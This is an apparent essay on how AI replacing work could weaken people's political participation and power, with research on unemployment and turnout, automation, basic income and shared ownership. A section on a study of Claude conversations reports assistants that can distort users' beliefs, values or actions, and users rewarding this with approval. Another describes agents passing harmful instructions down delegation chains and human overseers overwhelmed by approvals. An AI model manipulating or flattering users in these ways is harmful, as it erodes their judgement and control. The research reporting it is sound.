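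One expert, in predictions published by Imagining the Digital Future, expects people to reserve some work for humans, even where humans aren't better at it, to preserve dignity, trust and connection. Such a rule is easy to defend when a worse result does little harm. Protecting someone's self-respect can justify a badly restored chair, but not a missed cancer. Officials would also have to be honest with workers about why their jobs exist, because a woman whose supervisor called her work essential would feel worse than useless if she found out that an agent redid it every night.

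Demand for this work is also limited. Each hour that one person spends visiting, tutoring or listening to another requires someone who wants that hour of attention. If every adult did this for 35 hours a week, the average person would have to receive nearly as much attention, or about five hours a day. Most would find that exhausting. At eight hours a week, the average would be little more than an hour a day, which many people would welcome from a teacher, a coach or a visitor. Guaranteed jobs of this kind could therefore probably occupy everyone for one day a week, but not for a full working week.

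## Does losing work weaken people's hold on power?

People who fear gradual disempowerment worry most that governments will ignore the public, and the psychological effects of joblessness may make that more likely. A government could ignore all of a town's residents even if coaching and visiting kept every one of them busy one day a week.

Suppose a woman loses her job at a parcel depot. She sees fewer people, feels less sure of herself and leaves her union. After a while she stops following the news, misses an election and doesn't join the march her old colleagues organise. If millions of people did the same, politicians would have less reason to seek their support. At the same time, people would be losing the power to strike and governments would stop needing their taxes, so people would have little leverage left except their votes.

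Political life in Marienthal shrank in roughly this way, but the villagers were also very poor. More recent evidence supports some steps of this chain much better than others.

### Whether jobless people vote less

Unemployed Americans vote less than employed ones. In *Beyond Opportunity Costs*, Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2018) analysed twenty national elections between 1974 and 2014, using a government survey with about 112,000 interviews per election. After allowing for age, income, race and other differences, they found a statistically significant gap in eighteen of the twenty. The gap was 7.6 percentage points in 1982, when unemployment was highest, and 7.0 in 2000, when it was lowest. Lack of time probably doesn't explain it, since people without jobs have more free time than workers and spend more time on television, family and sleep.

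Some unemployed people might have voted less anyway. Azzollini (2023), in *Doubly disadvantaged*, accounted for this by following the same British people over time, using data from 1991 to 2020. Unemployment lowered their turnout by about 5% of a standard deviation, which is a little over two percentage points if 70% of people vote. The drop was 21% of a standard deviation, or nearly ten points, at age 20, and there was no clear effect after 35.

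*Off to a Bad Start* found a similar pattern in Germany, where unemployment slowed the growth of political interest in early adulthood, with lasting effects, but made no difference later in life. People seem to form political habits when they are young, partly at work. Azzollini cites Swedish research in which losing a job reduced turnout less among people whose former colleagues mostly voted.

So far AI has mainly reduced the hiring of young people, who are at the age when joblessness does the most political damage. Those who have never had a job also have no former colleagues to learn from. For older people, the link between losing work and feeling less in control looks weak, and retirees, on average, even seem to gain a sense of control over their lives.

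The direct effect on elections would be modest. If half of all adults lost their jobs and each became seven percentage points less likely to vote, national turnout would fall by 3.5 points.

### When losing work makes people more active

Unemployed Americans often start voting again after a while, but mostly when unemployment is high. In 1982, when it was high, people who had been out of work for about three months were 3.8 percentage points more likely to vote than those who had just lost their jobs. In 2000, when it was low, the difference was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote?* (2012) describes a comparison of people who lost their jobs in the four weeks before an election with people who lost them in the four weeks after. Where unemployment was high, losing a job seemed to encourage people to vote.

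Aytaç and colleagues think the reason is anger. When many people are out of work, opposition candidates blame the government, so unemployed people stop blaming themselves. The researchers tested this on 750 unemployed Americans shortly before the 2016 election. Some read a story about a woman struggling to find a job, some read the same story followed by a passage blaming politicians, and the rest read nothing. The story alone made people feel less guilty but no more inclined to vote. Adding the passage made them angrier and raised their intention to vote by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

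Intending to vote is easier than voting, so the real effect may be smaller. Still, feeling less ashamed of being jobless didn't make people want to vote, which gives some reason to doubt that ending the stigma would bring them back into politics.

Protest also depends on more than hardship. *Economic grievances and political protest* (Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues, 2019) found in data from 28 European countries that lasting disadvantage made people less politically active, while worsening prospects made them more active. Lasting disadvantage did not keep people away where others were already organising protests.

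People may protest when they lose something and withdraw once they are used to being without it. That could explain two findings from Spain that seem to conflict. Galais and Lorenzini (2017) found that grievances over unemployment led people to protest, while Munoz and Galais, in *Unemployment and Political Apathy*, found that political interest and participation fell after some time without work. Democratic Audit's *Fierce but short-lived* (2015) likewise predicts that protest set off by a sudden crisis will fade. If AI agents replaced workers on a large scale, people might be most politically active early in the transition.

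The best evidence that losing work can draw people into politics comes from Brazil. *Job Loss and Political Entry* (Barros and Schmeißer, 2024) compares people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers elsewhere who kept theirs. Losing a job made people over 12% more likely to join a political party, 6% more likely to run for local office at the next election, and up to 28% more likely to run at the two after that. These are increases from low rates, since only about a tenth of Brazilian voters belong to a party and far fewer ever run for office.

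Unemployment benefits increased political activity further, especially among better-educated people, probably because recipients could spend less time looking for work. This supports the optimists' hope that people with an income and free time would spend some of that time on public life. But candidacies rose most where councillors were best paid and among people who could expect to lose the most income, so some candidates were probably looking for a job, and there are too few council seats for everyone an agent replaces.

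### When a machine takes the job

People respond differently when they lose work to machines than when they lose it to foreign competition. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compares how industrial robots and Chinese imports affected American counties between 2000 and 2016. Both reduced household incomes by broadly similar amounts, but only robots reduced voter turnout.

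Each additional robot per thousand workers cost about 13 votes, while earlier research suggests that it cost only about six jobs. Some people who kept their jobs must therefore have stopped voting too. (This ratio can't hold indefinitely. At two lost voters per lost job, the United States would run out of voters long before it ran out of jobs.)

People who lose work to automation may vote less because they think voting can't stop it. In a survey experiment, Chugunova and colleagues found that people considered layoffs caused by automation more inevitable than layoffs caused by imports, and thought the federal government less able to do anything about them. Political parties also bought fewer and cheaper advertisements in the regions most exposed to robots, and those advertisements were more likely to discuss jobs lost to trade. The parties may have neglected these regions because turnout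 was low, or people may have stopped voting because nobody addressed their problem, and each could make the other worse.

Just believing that AI will replace workers may have a similar effect. For *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Granulo, Raff and Fuchs ran experiments with about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. People who saw AI presented as replacing labour reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI, than those who saw it presented as creating jobs. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that telling people they can still shape AI's future through democratic choices might help.

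These people still care what happens. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that 37.5% of respondents expected AI to harm workers and consumers in a range of ways, and that these respondents favoured taxing and regulating it. They may want limits on AI without believing they can get them, though a politician who told them whom to blame might persuade them otherwise.

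Unions could also help. In *Engaged robots, disengaged workers*, Gonzalez-Rostani found that workers exposed to automation in several rich democracies were less likely to vote, protest or feel close to a party, but that the effect was smaller where unions were strong. But automation also seems to weaken unions. In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) found that robots reduced union membership in the United States, and argued that this was because they made skilled workers more productive, so those workers gave up more when they spent time on union activity. AI agents could weaken unions more directly by replacing their members.

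Ordinary layoffs have had much smaller political effects. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) studied about 85,000 official notices of American layoffs and plant closures. A sizable announcement lowered a county's turnout by only 0.14 percentage points. It moved votes towards the Democrats but didn't clearly change who won. Government payments to residents rose afterwards, apparently because more people qualified under existing rules, not because politicians had responded to them.

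Nobody has observed a society reach the point where people take little part in politics and the state hardly needs their work or taxes. Oil-rich countries are the nearest comparison, and they have fared very differently from one another.

### What people hand over to an assistant

People can also lose control of decisions by delegating them, whether or not they have a job. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

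They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

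Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard when there are only four levels. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the assistant wrote.

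| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential. It probably understates the harm, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

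Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked for word-for-word scripts to send to a partner. Users were also more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so training an assistant to please people might make the problem worse.

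Such conversations became a larger share of those that users sent feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since different people may have begun sending feedback. Assistants have also changed since then, so the rates could be different now.

Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to gradual disempowerment through work. They expect people working with AI to outcompete people working alone before AI agents compete with people directly. If this joint work doesn't reflect the values of the people doing it, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want while they still have jobs. Sharma and colleagues describe the wider scenario as more permanent, because people shut out of these systems would have fewer ways to act on their values.

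This measure of empowerment can't detect a wider loss of political power. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. A whole population could therefore score well and still have no influence over its government.

In the forest example, a planning office would count the resident's comment as public participation even if it misstated her view. If agents wrote most comments, petitions and letters to politicians, participation could appear to rise while officials learned less about what people wanted.

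### Authority without understanding

People can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can't navigate by the stars loses nothing important if she has GPS. But a person responsible for a decision needs enough skill to recognise a bad one.

Suppose a housing officer decides 70 applications in a 35-hour week, or one every half hour. Agents then start preparing 2,100 decisions a week for her approval, which leaves her one minute for each. She still has the legal power to refuse any of them, but no time to work out which ones she should. Her successor may never have worked through an application from start to finish, and might not spot a mistake even with half an hour.

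In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply ideas from the study of human organisations to this kind of problem. One is "span of control", the number of workers a manager can supervise effectively. They think it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many mistakes. In the housing office, a rule requiring human approval would achieve little unless it also limited the number of cases per officer.

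Another is the "authority gradient", an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so large that people stop communicating properly. A junior pilot may not dare to point out a captain's error. The housing officer may likewise hesitate to overrule an agent that has been right a thousand times, especially if she would have to explain any mistake.

Ministers have always signed papers they haven't read, but they depend on officials who can object, leak a document or refuse to carry out an order. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. They warn that today's AI systems comply with any request that doesn't break a firm rule. When agents delegate to other agents in a chain, a harmful instruction could pass all the way down without anyone questioning it.

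One proposal is for agents to question ambiguous requests and sometimes ask a person to check them. This would help only if the person understood the matter well enough to answer. It also wouldn't necessarily protect the public from the person in charge, who might approve a harmful instruction.

Tasks are safer to delegate when the results are easy to check or undo. Software can check an agent's mathematical proof, and a person can delete a bad draft, but open-ended research is hard to check and a sent email is hard to recall. People could save their limited attention for decisions that are hard to check or undo. Tomašev and colleagues add that monitoring an agent closely can cost so much that a human worker is cheaper for high-stakes tasks. If so, employers would have a reason to keep people in some of the most important jobs, but only where they would otherwise pay for close monitoring.

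### What each policy does for purpose and for influence

The policies that might replace what work gave people need a second test, which is whether they would leave people with any power.

Cash payments have had mixed effects on political participation. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the American trial of $1,000 a month had no effect. But PoliSciData's *Finland's Basic Income Raised Voter Turnout, Especially Among Marginal Voters* reports that the Finnish payment increased voting, perhaps because it freed people from the job centre's demands.

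Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) found that a 10% larger payment raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among the young and the poor. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that unconditional payments to American households didn't change how often parents voted, but that children from the poorer families voted more as adults. A lasting basic income might therefore prevent some of the political damage that joblessness does to young people.

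Guaranteed jobs might also increase voter turnout. PoliSciData's *Public Sector Jobs Boost Turnout* reports that Norwegians voted more when they had public-sector jobs, but only while they worked locally. They may have been voting partly to choose their employer. A guaranteed job would not restore the power to strike, though, because a strike by workers like the furniture restorers of Gramatneusiedl would not stop essential services such as trains.

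Shorter hours are more promising while employers still need people, because they spread necessary jobs among more workers, who can then strike together. Civic roles vary in how much power they give people over the government. A volunteer who phones a lonely pensioner helps her but gains no such power, while a juror can stop the state from imprisoning someone.

Shared ownership could give people influence that doesn't depend on their work. Jacobin's *We Need to Move Beyond Robot Doomerism* (2026) argues for an automated society in which states and worker-owned firms put technology to public use. Members of a worker-owned firm can share its profits and vote on what its machines do. But a firm with 1,000 worker-owners might come to need only 20 of them. If people lose their votes when they leave, those 20 will control the firm. If everyone keeps a vote, most voters will eventually know little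 about how the firm works, and they may approve whatever its AI agents recommend.

Alaska's Permanent Fund shows how people can own something together and have little say over it. *Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend* (2024) explains that a constitutional amendment created the fund but an ordinary law created the dividend. Route Fifty's *When You Give Alaskans a Universal Basic Income, They Still Keep Working* (2018) reports that the fund held $60.1 billion and that the state cut the dividend in 2016 during a budget crisis. Residents could vote against the politicians responsible, but they could not withdraw their shares of the fund. Protecting the dividend in the constitution would make it more secure, and letting residents vote on decisions at the companies the fund invests in would give them more control.

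The table gives a judgement on each policy in an economy where agents do most of the work. The judgements on influence rest more on reasoning than on trials, because researchers have mostly tested these policies for their effects on wellbeing and employment.

| Policy | Does it support purpose? | Does it support collective influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A little. It gives people security and choice, but nobody needs them to do anything. | A little. It may help people take part in politics, but they depend on the state and have nothing to withhold. |
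| Job guarantee | Probably, if people can see that the work is useful. | Weakly. Colleagues can organise, but a strike would cost the government little. |
| Shorter hours | Yes, while there is necessary work to share. | Yes, but only for as long as employers need the workers. |
| Civic roles | Often, if other people really depend on them. | Only if the role includes power over a decision. |
| Shared ownership of capital | Little by itself. | Potentially the most, if owners have votes they understand how to use and the state can't easily take the assets away. |

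A sense of purpose doesn't give a person power. A woman who lives on a basic income and reads with schoolchildren every Tuesday may be sure that her life matters, yet have no way to stop the government from halving her payments. Her neighbour might own voting shares in the company that runs the local data centre and use them well once a year, but feel no purpose the rest of the time. Governments will probably find it easier to help the neighbour, because they can offer him similar work at the school without giving up any power.
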